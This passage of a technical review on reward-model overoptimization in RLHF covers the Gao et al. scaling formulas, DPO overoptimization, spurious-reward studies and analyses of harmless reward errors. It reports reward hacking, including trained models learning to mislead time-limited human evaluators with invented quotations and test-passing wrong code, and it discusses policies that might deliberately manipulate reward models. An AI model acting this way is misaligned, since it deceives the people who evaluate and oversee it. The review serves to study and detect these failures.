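The trained models had become better at making errors look right. On the reading task, they invented more convincing quotations and statistics, and their arguments were less often self-contradictory. Their incorrect programs were harder to read and could pass all of an evaluator's tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full test set and the original model's passed 58.3%, but the evaluator's own tests revealed a mistake only in the original model's program.

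Wen and colleagues ruled out several other explanations for the rise in evaluators' errors. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, so a few gullible people can't account for it. On the programming task, evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs and wrote slightly more tests, so reduced effort doesn't explain it either. When the researchers trained directly on correctness, correctness improved and the model's wrong answers misled people far less often, so the problem was the reward and not the training method.

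One could object that the researchers built the weakness into the programming reward by using only two easy tests. They respond that this reward correlated with human verdicts (0.59) almost as well as different evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). The objection doesn't apply to the Chatbot Arena result, because that reward came from a widely used source of human preferences.

The time limits matter more, because few people can read 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, in three minutes. Even before training, the evaluators' error rate on the reading task was above 40%, and random guessing between the two options would give 50%. The experiment is strong evidence about hurried evaluators, but Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit or the evaluators' skill. The answer key for the reading task also came from people, three to five per question, who had no time limit.

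This failure is harder to detect during training than the one in the summaries. The gap between learned reward and human approval may stay small, and reading a few samples may not help because the same errors can mislead the reader. Developers can check for it by including questions with known answers in each round of human evaluation and tracking how often evaluators approve wrong outputs. If that rate rises from one checkpoint to the next, part of the rise in approval comes from more persuasive errors.

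## A simulated true reward and the formula for the peak, 2022

Stiennon and colleagues could measure the true score for only a handful of policies, because people had to compare summaries for each one. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the people with a gold reward model, which let them obtain complete curves for many reward models. The curves were smooth enough to fit with formulas that predict where the true score will peak.

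### A reward model in place of people

The experiment used the same kinds of prompts and models as InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model that follows written instructions. It had five steps:

1. A policy that had already learned from human demonstrations wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts.
2. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, taken from the InstructGPT project, scored both answers in each pair.
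3. The researchers marked the answer with the higher gold score as the preferred one. This gave them 100,000 labeled comparisons, of which they held out 10% for validation.
4. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the remaining comparisons. These played the part of the reward model that a developer would normally train on human labels.
5. They optimized the policy against each smaller reward model, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n, and tracked both the smaller model's score (the learned reward) and the gold score (the true score).

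The gold model is larger than the others because, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains, human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture fully, and a small reward model that learns from a much larger one is similarly limited. However, the labels were less noisy than human ones, because the answer with the higher gold score was always labeled as the better one. Gao and colleagues also tried drawing the labels at random from the gold model's predicted preferences, but the results were noisier.

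### KL distance under best-of-n

For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues calculated the KL distance from n alone:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula comes from ranking all the policy's possible outputs by learned reward. Let $u$ be the share that score below a given output. For a single random output, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ outputs, its density is $n u^{n-1}$, which is also the factor by which selection changes an output's probability. The KL distance is the average logarithm of that factor over the selected outputs, or $\log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]$. The average of $\log u$ for the selected outputs is $-1/n$, so the KL distance is $\log n - (n-1)/n$.

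This derivation assumes that the n samples are all different. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. Selection can at most double the probability of the better one, so the true KL distance never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when n² times the probability of the likeliest output is far below 1. Long free-form answers usually meet this condition, but multiple-choice answers don't.

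### Two formulas and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted scores against $d$, the square root of the KL distance, because Bai and colleagues had found that learned reward grows roughly in proportion to it. With the true score set to 0 for the starting policy, these formulas fitted best:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ are positive and differ for each method and reward model. A larger $a$ means faster improvement, and a larger $b$ means the improvement fades sooner. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying various options rather than deriving them from a theory.

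The true score peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is $a - 2bd$, so the peak is at $d = a/(2b)$. For reinforcement learning the slope is $a - b\log d - b$, which is zero when $\log d = a/b - 1$. Substituting each value of $d into its formula gives the height of the peak.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| $d$ at the peak | $a/(2b)$ | $e^{a/b-1}$ |
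| True score at the peak | $a^2/(4b)$ | $b\,e^{a/b-1}$ |
| $d$ where the true score is back to 0 | $a/b$ | $e^{a/b}$ |

(A figure caption in the paper gives $a/(2b)$ as the maximum score for best-of-n, but that is the position of the peak, not its height.)

In an invented reinforcement learning run with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the true score peaks at $d = e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5, which is a KL distance of about 20 nats. The score there is 0.4 × 4.5, or about 1.8. It returns to its starting level at $d = e^{2.5}$, a KL distance of about 148 nats, and beyond that the policy is worse than before training. The curve is fairly flat near the top, so stopping at 10 or 40 nats would lose less than 8% of the gain.

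Lowering $b$ from 0.4 to 0.35 moves the peak from 20 nats to 41. A small error in constants estimated early in a run can misplace the peak by a factor of two.

Best-of-n is less likely to do serious damage because its KL distance grows slowly as n increases. With invented constants of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the true score peaks at 4 nats, or about 150 samples per prompt. It falls back to its starting level at 16 nats, which would take about 24 million samples per prompt.

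The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near the start of training, because its slope becomes infinite as $d$ approaches 0. Gao and colleagues tried replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1+d)$, which keeps the slope finite, but the new formula extrapolated substantially worse. They also tried a power of $d$, which required a third constant. The best fits used a very small power, which behaves almost like a logarithm.

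### Predicting the true score but not the gap

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran an experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula extrapolated well. This is much stronger evidence than a good fit to existing data, because many formulas with two adjustable constants can fit a curve with a single peak. The test of the reinforcement learning formula was weaker. They fitted its constants to the early part of each curve and compared the prediction with the rest, but they had already seen the full curves when they chose the formula.

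The researchers could not find a satisfactory formula for the learned reward. It looked linear in $d$, but the best-of-n curves bent slightly, and for both methods the fits underestimated the learned reward at large KL distances. The formulas therefore predict the true score but not the gap between it and the learned reward. Developers, however, usually have the whole learned-reward curve and few measurements of the true score. To estimate $a$ and $b$, they need true scores at several KL distances.

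The formulas also describe averages over many prompts, and single prompts can behave quite differently. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, a 12-million-parameter reward model picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, it picked an answer about a tornado, which had a higher learned reward but a gold score of -0.34. With 30,000, it picked a description of a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's, although most people would presumably consider the sponge a better answer.

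### Reward-model size, data and policy size

Both constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, however, one value of $a$ worked for every size, and only $b$ fell as the reward model grew. With $a$ fixed, a smaller $b$ makes the peak later and higher.

Gao and colleagues think $b$ mostly reflects errors on outputs unlike the reward model's training data, so they interpret its decline as a gain in robustness. They attribute part of the remaining gap to regression to the mean, which widens the gap without lowering the true score. A commenter on their forum post about the paper doubted that the two effects separate so neatly. The person who replied defended the separation for simple random noise but agreed that the distinction is blurry in other cases.

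More training data raised the true score and reduced overoptimization, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the true score substantially, while training four times on the same comparisons left it unchanged. There was also weak evidence that reward models with the same validation loss withstand optimization equally well, regardless of their size and amount of training data.

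Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how $a$ and $b$ change with the amount of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* supplies a related rule, for the highest true score that a given number of comparisons can support. In its mathematical model, the gain over the starting policy is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ is the KL distance, $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among outputs, and $p$ is the share of all outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning is that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ outputs, and the best of $N$ normally distributed values exceeds the average by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$. A developer can't choose well among outputs that the data says nothing about.

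The paper tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak true score under best-of-n closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest reward model, $\log M$ fitted almost as well, but $M$ and $\sqrt{M}$ fitted much worse.

Extra labels therefore bring small and shrinking gains. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, increasing the comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 would raise it by only a quarter. The rule also suggests a limit on optimization, because the useful KL distance grows with $\log M$, by about 2.3 nats per tenfold increase in data. The experiments only selected or reweighted existing outputs, so the rule still needs a test on policies trained by reinforcement learning.

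Policy size mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected, though they compared only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, which are too few to establish a trend. The larger policy started with a better true score and gained less from optimization, but both policies' true scores peaked at almost the same KL distance, with almost the same gap between learned reward and true score.

### The KL penalty and early stopping

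Gao and colleagues left out the KL penalty in most of their runs. In a separate experiment, they varied its weight while keeping the policy and the reward model at 1.2 billion parameters each. At any KL distance, the true score was the same for every weight. A stronger penalty only made the policy settle at a smaller KL distance. The penalty therefore had the same effect on the true score as training without it and stopping earlier.

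At the same KL distance, the learned reward was higher in runs with a penalty, so the gap was wider even though the true score was no lower. Someone comparing the gaps of two runs with different penalties could wrongly conclude that the policy with the wider gap was worse.

In the forum discussion, a reader pointed out that the two kinds of run must produce different policies that the gold model happens to rate equally, and asked why. The answer, offered as a tentative guess, was that runs with a stronger penalty need many more steps to reach the same KL distance, and the extra steps may add exploitation that would disappear with a good enough reward model. Gao and colleagues had seen the same behavior in other environments, but it seemed sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training algorithm. They were less confident in this result than in the paper's other results.

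That caution seems justified, because other sources conflict with the result. Lambert's textbook states that a stronger penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL distance but requires more training steps. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that periodically resetting the penalty's reference point from the starting policy to the current one worked better than using a weaker penalty without resets. When a 1-billion-parameter model learned to summarize, more steps between resets also gave a better trade-off between KL distance and true score.

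*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compared KL penalties of several strengths with a method that estimates which outputs the reward model's training data covers. That method avoided overoptimization at larger KL distances than the penalties did. If the method of restraining the policy changes the true score at a given KL distance, then $a$ and $b$ also depend on that method, and constants fitted to one training setup may not apply to another.

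In theory, a KL penalty can also fail completely. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied reward models with heavy-tailed errors, where extremely large errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. They showed that some policies then obtain arbitrarily high learned reward despite the penalty, while being no better than the starting policy. The reward models they measured appeared to have light-tailed errors, but they warn that future sources of reward may not.

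### Limits of the gold-model design

The gold-model design leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. In their forum post, Gao and colleagues suggest that this mismatch may be most of the difficulty of giving an AI system the right goal. Their formulas may therefore describe a milder problem than the one developers face.

The experiments also covered a narrow range of conditions. All the models belonged to the GPT-3 family, and the reinforcement learning runs mostly used default hyperparameters. The researchers saw visually similar curves in one other environment, where a model answers questions using a web browser, but did not report a full analysis.

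Gao and colleagues expected that their formulas might break down for policies able to manipulate the reward model deliberately. Their own policies were too weak to do this, so the experiments provide no evidence about it. A manipulative policy might improve steadily and then change its behavior abruptly, and a smooth curve fitted to the earlier data would not predict the change. They therefore advised caution in extrapolating the results to more capable models.

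### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Some training methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimizes

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred output and $y_l$ the rejected one. This is the Bradley–Terry loss with $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ in place of the reward model's score, so the policy acts as its own reward model. A smaller $\beta$ lets it move further from the starting policy.

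Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether such methods overoptimize too. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of $\beta$. The true score was the share of posts for which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

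Under all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL distance increased. Runs with a small $\beta$ often did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data, and then got worse. IPO was the least prone to this. The 1-billion-parameter model began to overoptimize almost at once, while the largest overoptimized less. This doesn't necessarily contradict Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size hardly matters, because in these methods a larger policy is also a larger reward model.

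The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL distance. But a quadratic curve in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted them about as well. The data therefore supports a single hump when plotted against $d$, but not the logarithm in particular. The choice of formula affects predictions of when the score falls back to its starting value, which happens at four times the peak's KL distance for the quadratic in $d$ and about seven times for the logarithmic formula.

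Rafailov and colleagues explain the decline with a small example. Suppose there are three possible outputs, and the data contains one judgment that the first is better than the second, one that the second is better than the first, and none about the third. The DPO loss depends only on how the probabilities of the first two compare, and it is lowest when they are equal. A policy that splits its probability evenly between those two minimizes the loss, but so does one that always produces the third. Real preference data covers a tiny fraction of possible outputs, so training can shift probability to outputs that nobody has judged without raising the loss.

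These methods have no separate learned-reward curve, and the closest substitutes predict the true score poorly. For DPO and SLiC, the policy's accuracy at telling preferred outputs from rejected ones had little or no correlation with its win rate. The apparent correlation for IPO came entirely from larger models being better at both. The training loss was no more informative, so developers who use these methods need a true score even more than developers who have a reward model.

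### Replications in 2025 and 2026

Later papers have found the same rise and fall in new settings, but they offer less support for the exact formulas. *RePO* (2025) trained models with a preference method that uses no reference model, so it had no KL distance to plot. It replaced $d$ with the average margin between the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected outputs, and the reinforcement learning formula still fitted the GPT-4 win rates. This suggests the formula is flexible, but it doesn't test the relationship with KL distance.

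*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) also used a gold model, and found that repeatedly retraining the reward model reduces overoptimization, although the improvements begin to level off after three rounds. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same pattern of overoptimization with rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. On medical questions, the true score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the learned reward kept rising to 72%.

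Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, applied the design to creative writing, with LLM judges as the reward models. Their gold model was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained to predict which of two Reddit stories had more votes. It labeled pairs of stories, and they trained smaller judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on those labels. They then trained policies with a version of DPO in which a small judge compares new pairs of stories from the current policy, and expressed the gold model's judgments of the policies as Elo ratings.

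Larger judges generally produced better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy, which agrees with Gao and colleagues' result for reward-model size. Validation accuracy was a less reliable predictor of policy quality. Some judges reasoned before giving a verdict and others answered immediately. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on human-written stories, but the immediate judges produced the policy with the higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. Policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more after the peak, an average of 130 Elo points by the end of the run, compared with 60 for those trained with immediate judges. The two kinds of judge also differed in training method, so the reasoning may not be the cause.

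In one setting, a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge was trained on the gold labels. The policy trained with it peaked at 803 Elo but had fallen to 501 by step 460. A policy trained for equally long with the less accurate, off-the-shelf version of the judge was at 542. Anyone who compared only the final checkpoints would have wrongly picked the off-the-shelf judge.

The effect of policy size also differed from the 2022 result. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of the run, the 4-billion-parameter policy at about step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter policy at about step 130. Gao and colleagues compared peaks by KL distance, so the results would be compatible if the larger policies moved further in KL distance with each step. The surviving KL records are incomplete and partly smoothed, so they can't be used to check this. Raychev and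 colleagues did not fit a formula relating true score to KL distance for the same reason.

They also checked what the gold model was rewarding. In one setting with an immediate judge, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated checkpoint shared the same opening line. The gold model compared stories one pair at a time, so it could not penalize a policy for repeating itself across prompts. A different, larger judge compared the best policies from the two kinds of training in two settings and chose the one trained with an immediate judge in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. The gold model was an immediate judge, so part of the advantage it measured may have been a preference common to immediate judges.

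## Reward errors that did no harm, 2025 and 2026

In many of the runs described so far, the true score fell after the gap widened. But the gap can also widen while the policy keeps improving, and a few kinds of reward error speed up that improvement.

### Constant offsets and random noise

A constant offset in the learned reward changes its gap from the true score but not the ranking of outputs, so best-of-n picks the same output as it would with the true score. The offset usually doesn't affect reinforcement learning either, because common algorithms compare each output's score with the average for the same prompt, which cancels the constant. This holds even if the offset differs between prompts, although the average gap may then move when the mix of prompts changes. A bonus that depends on the output, such as extra points for length, can change the ranking, so it may do harm.

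Random noise makes the gap grow, as in Gao and colleagues' example with equal variances. In general, write the learned reward as $X + Z$, where $X$ is true quality and $Z$ is independent noise, both normally distributed with mean zero. Among outputs with learned reward $p$, the average true quality is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=p] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}\;p$$

The fraction is $\mathrm{Var}(X)$, the covariance between quality and learned reward, divided by the variance of the learned reward. If quality has a variance of 1 and the reward error has a variance of 0.5, the fraction is two thirds. Outputs with a learned reward of 3 have an average quality of 2, and those with a learned reward of 6 have an average quality of 4. The gap between learned reward and average quality doubles from 1 to 2, but average quality doubles too. Statisticians call this effect regression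 to the mean.

The same fraction applies to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight β. In theory, the best policy for that objective multiplies each output's starting probability by $e^{(X+Z)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. When X and Z are normally distributed, this reweighting raises the average learned reward by $(\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z))/\beta$ and average quality by $\mathrm{Var}(X)/\beta$.

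Multiplying the learned reward by two thirds removes a gap of this kind. A developer can estimate the fraction from the starting policy's outputs, rescale the learned reward, and check whether the gap still widens. If it does, simple noise is not the whole explanation. If the gap stops widening, that is weaker evidence that simple noise explains it, because few datasets can show whether the noise is still normal at high rewards. In this example, a learned reward of 6 is 4.9 standard deviations above the average, a level that about one in two million of the starting policy's outputs would reach. If the noise has heavy tails, as in Kwa and colleagues' analysis, the learned reward can rise without any gain in quality.

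### Errors that barely affect training

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) asked which reward errors change what a policy learns. They studied policy gradient algorithms, which adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that raises its average reward. Their theory covers a single prompt with a finite list of outputs, and assumes exact gradients and very small training steps. The policy is a linear softmax, in which each output has a fixed list of features, its logit is a weighted sum of those features, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit.

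In the simplest version, no two outputs share features, so training on one output leaves the logits of the others alone. Each logit then changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathrm{logit}_t(y) = \pi_t(y)\,\bigl[r(y) - V_t\bigr]$$

where $\pi_t(y)$ is the output's current probability, $r(y)$ its reward in training, and $V_t$ the policy's current average reward.

Errors on low-reward outputs matter little because of the bracketed term. $V_t$ never falls during this kind of training, so if an output scores below the starting average, training pushes it down throughout, whether its reward is -0.3 or -0.9. The important exception is an excellent output that gets a low reward by mistake.

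Errors on improbable outputs matter little because of the factor $\pi_t(y)$. An output with a probability of one in a million barely moves, even if its reward is badly wrong. One might expect this in practice, since training rarely samples such outputs, but Shang and colleagues proved it even for exact gradients, which take every output into account. Suppose the wrongly scored outputs start with a total probability of at most

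$$\frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10B^2T}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest error and $B$ the length of the longest feature vector. Then, until time $T$, the policy assigns any set of outputs a probability within $\epsilon$ of what it would have been after training on the true reward.

This guarantee weakens quickly as $T$ grows. With $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $\Delta = B = 1$, it requires the wrongly scored outputs to have a total probability of at most about 5 in a million at $T = 1$, and only 2 in ten billion at $T = 2$. The bound is a worst case and probably much too strict, but it gives no reason to expect an error on a rare output to stay harmless through a longer run.

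### A low reward for a mediocre output

A reward error can also help. In one of Shang and colleagues' experiments, the best output has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and all the others have -1. To use invented probabilities, suppose the policy starts with 0.01 on the best output, 0.2 on the mediocre one, and the rest spread over many bad outputs. The average reward is then -0.62. Under the true reward, the mediocre output's logit rises at a rate of 0.2 × 1.42, or 0.28, and the best output's at 0.01 × 1.62, or 0.016.

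The mediocre output therefore gains probability so quickly that the best output's probability falls. Once the policy produces the mediocre output almost every time, the average reward is close to 0.8. The best output's reward is then only about 0.2 above the average and its probability is tiny, so training stalls.

If a reward model wrongly gives the mediocre output a reward of -1, the average learned reward starts at -0.98. The mediocre output's logit then falls slightly and the best output's logit rises at a rate of 0.01 × 1.98, so the error doesn't pull the policy away from the best output.

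Shang and colleagues proved that the time this error saves can be arbitrarily large if the best output's starting probability is low enough. In their experiments, policies trained on the true reward first concentrated on the mediocre output and stagnated, while policies trained with the error went directly to the best one. The difference grew as the best output's starting probability fell. They saw similar results when they estimated gradients from samples.

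The run trained on the faulty reward might look worse for a while. With the true reward, the true score climbs quickly to about 0.8 and stays there, while with the faulty reward it rises slowly at first but ends near 1. An early comparison would favor the run that ends with the lower true score.

The same mechanism can make a reward error harmful even if the policy doesn't exploit it. If a bad but common output gets a middling reward, the policy can stall on it, even though the reward model still ranks the best output first. The learned reward then stalls as well, which distinguishes this failure from overoptimization.

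Language models share features between outputs and learn from many prompts at once, so the theory might not apply to them. Shang and colleagues tested one implication by training Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to follow two formatting instructions at once. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave one point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, the model sometimes learned only that one with partial credit but learned both with the stricter reward. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well. In some other cases with one easier instruction, the model learned both quickly with partial credit and the stricter reward failed, so the model's starting probability of following each instruction isn't enough to predict which reward will work better.

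They also trained four language models with 13 reward models each, using another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true score. The usual accuracy measure counts every pair of outputs that a reward model ranks wrongly. They modified it to ignore a wrong ranking if the worse output still scored below the policy's average. The modified measure was usually better at predicting which reward models would raise the true score most. But its correlation with the actual gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so knowing which errors are harmless in theory is not yet enough to predict how a run will go.

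### Imperfect reward models that won the early epochs

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same Princeton group, reports that training on some reward models at first raised the true score faster than training on the true score itself. The researchers again used ArmoRM for the true score, and they trained the policy, Pythia-2.8B, for six epochs, or passes through the prompts.

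They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences. The models differed in how many of their training pairs came from the policy's own outputs; the rest came from UltraFeedback, an existing dataset. They also made a compressed copy of ArmoRM, which kept every ranking but moved the scores closer together. The table shows ArmoRM, the compressed copy and three of the five trained models. Reward variance is the variance of a reward model's scores for the policy's outputs on the same prompt, averaged over prompts.

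| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's outputs only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback outputs only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

In the first couple of epochs, one of the imperfect reward models gave the best results. With longer training, the true score under such models leveled off sooner than it did under ArmoRM and sometimes fell. The compressed copy ranked every pair correctly but raised the true score significantly more slowly than less accurate models did.

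Reward variance helps explain these results. If all the outputs a policy is likely to produce get nearly the same reward, $r(y) - V_t$ is close to zero for each and training has little effect. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the variance, so dividing the variance by 8 doubles this lower bound. They put all the rewards on a common scale before comparing them, because doubling every reward quadruples the variance.

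After one epoch, the correlation with the gain in true score was 0.83 for reward variance and 0.94 for an average of variance and accuracy. Only six reward models were tested, one of them constructed to have low variance, so the results are better evidence for the general idea than for the exact correlations.

Of the five trained models, the one that had never seen the policy's outputs was the most accurate on UltraFeedback and the least accurate on those outputs (see the two accuracy columns). Models of this kind trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. A reward model's validation score on old data is therefore weak evidence of how a run will go, because training applies the model only to the policy's outputs.

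When a reward model is inaccurate, a steep learned-reward curve may reflect only how widely the model spreads its scores. In a second experiment, which used publicly available reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in learned reward. But it was inaccurate, and the true score did not rise to match.

### True scores that rose under uninformative rewards

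The true score can also rise when the reward contains no information about quality. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialized in mathematics, with a series of increasingly bad rewards. The true score, accuracy on the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500, started at 49.4%.

| What earned the reward | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 points |
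| The model's own most common answer before training | +27.1 points |
| A specific wrong answer | +24.1 points |
| A coin flip | +21.4 points |
| Any answer in the requested format | +13.8 points |

The coin-flip reward averages 0.5 whatever the policy writes, so its curve stays flat apart from noise while accuracy rises. Most other model families gained little from the uninformative rewards or got worse.

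Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to a habit the model already had. Before training, 65% of its answers contained Python code, although it had no way to run any, and those answers were right much more often than the rest. Under random rewards, the share of answers with code rose to 95.6%. Forcing the untrained model to begin its answers with a sentence about using Python raised accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the same group, reports a 19.4% improvement just from replacing the default prompt with a meaningless one. Much of the improvement therefore did not require teaching the model any mathematics.

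The training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each prompt and rewards each one relative to the group's average. With coin-flip rewards, the average push on any answer is zero, which doesn't explain why random rewards would strengthen a useful habit. Shao and colleagues suspected the cause was clipping, a safeguard that stops one update from raising a token's probability by more than about 20% of its current value. A token at 50% can gain 10 percentage points, but one at 5% can gain only 1, which might favor what the model already tends to do. Without clipping, they found no reliable gain, although results varied widely between random seeds.

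Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs with the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often improved without it. A version of Llama trained on a stronger model's outputs also improved under random rewards.

They propose that strong models are harmed less when a random reward mislabels answers. If $n_c$ of $G$ sampled answers are correct, the correct ones lose an expected $n_c(G-n_c)/G$ in credit compared with a perfect reward. This loss is largest when half the answers are correct, and it shrinks equally as the model approaches always right or always wrong. It also equals all the credit that a perfect reward would have given, so on average correct answers gain nothing at any level of accuracy. The formula may help explain why strong models have steadier curves, but not why the curves rise.

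Another explanation is contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that contamination makes Qwen2.5's results on MATH-500 unreliable. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, summarizes the evidence. When given 60% of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Shao and colleagues' own results also show a much clearer advantage for correct rewards on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, where the other rewards changed accuracy by between -0.4 and +4.5 points.

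Contamination can't be the full explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains on synthetic problems. They compared two checkpoints of OLMo 2, an open language model, from just before and just after the start of a training stage with more task-focused data. They trained both on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. When the answers came from the later checkpoint, that checkpoint gained an average of 13.7 points over 16 runs and the earlier one gained 2.9. Since the answers and rewards were identical, the difference must come from the starting models.

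Individual runs varied widely around these averages. When the stored answers came from the earlier checkpoint, the later checkpoint rose from 13.5% to 80% in its best run, but its average gain was 4.5 points. A single run with a random reward could therefore look like a breakthrough or a failure. *Checking the Checkers* treats the cause as unsettled because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

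A rising true score shows that the policy does better on the test, but not that the reward caused the improvement by identifying good outputs. A control run with random rewards helps separate that effect from other causes of improvement. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, the correct reward raised accuracy by 7.7 points more than a random reward did, and only that difference is clear evidence that the correct reward was informative. Several runs of each kind are necessary because results with random rewards vary so much.

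### Four curves for best-of-n

Khalaf and colleagues name four curves that the true score can follow as best-of-n selection gets stronger. The last column gives the simplest situation that leads to each.

| Their name | True score as n grows | Quality of outputs, from low to high learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | rises throughout | rises throughout |
| Reward hacking | rises, then falls | rises, then falls near the top |
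| Reward grokking | falls, then rises | falls, then rises near the top |
| Immediate decline | falls throughout | falls throughout |

The density behind the KL formula for best-of-n also shows where these curves come from. If $q(u)$ is the average true quality of outputs whose learned reward beats a share $u$ of all outputs, the expected true score is

$$f(n) = \int_0^1 q(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du$$

With n = 1, every rank counts equally. As n grows, the weight moves towards $u = 1$, and $f(n)$ approaches the quality of the highest-scoring outputs. The reward model affects $f(n)$ only through the order in which it ranks the outputs, and the gap does not enter the formula.

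Khalaf and colleagues state that their theorem, which allows at most one turning point, holds for any bounded, non-negative true score, but this is too broad. Suppose outputs are ranked by learned reward, and quality is 1 for the lowest 30% and for those between the 90th and 99th percentiles, and 0 for all others. In best-of-n, the true score is 0.39 at n = 1, falls to 0.26 at n = 2, climbs to 0.71 at n = 25, and then falls towards 0. The limit of one turning point holds for best-of-n if quality changes direction at most once as learned reward rises. This is plausible for many reward models, but a developer has to check it before treating a recovery, or a single peak, as final.

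### How long a gap stays harmless

If the true score keeps rising by more than its measurement error, a growing gap between it and the learned reward is not in itself a reason to stop training. The reward may be noisy, or it may be wrong about outputs that the policy rarely produces. But the rising score is evidence only about the outputs produced so far.

In one simulation, Khalaf and colleagues made the learned reward equal to the true score except among the top-scoring outputs, where a higher learned reward meant lower quality. In one version, this faulty region covered 5% of outputs. The chance that best-of-n picks an output from the region is $1 - 0.95^n$, which is 5% for one sample, 23% for 5 and 92% for 50. The reward model's errors are the same at every n, but they affect few choices when n is small and almost all of them when n is large.

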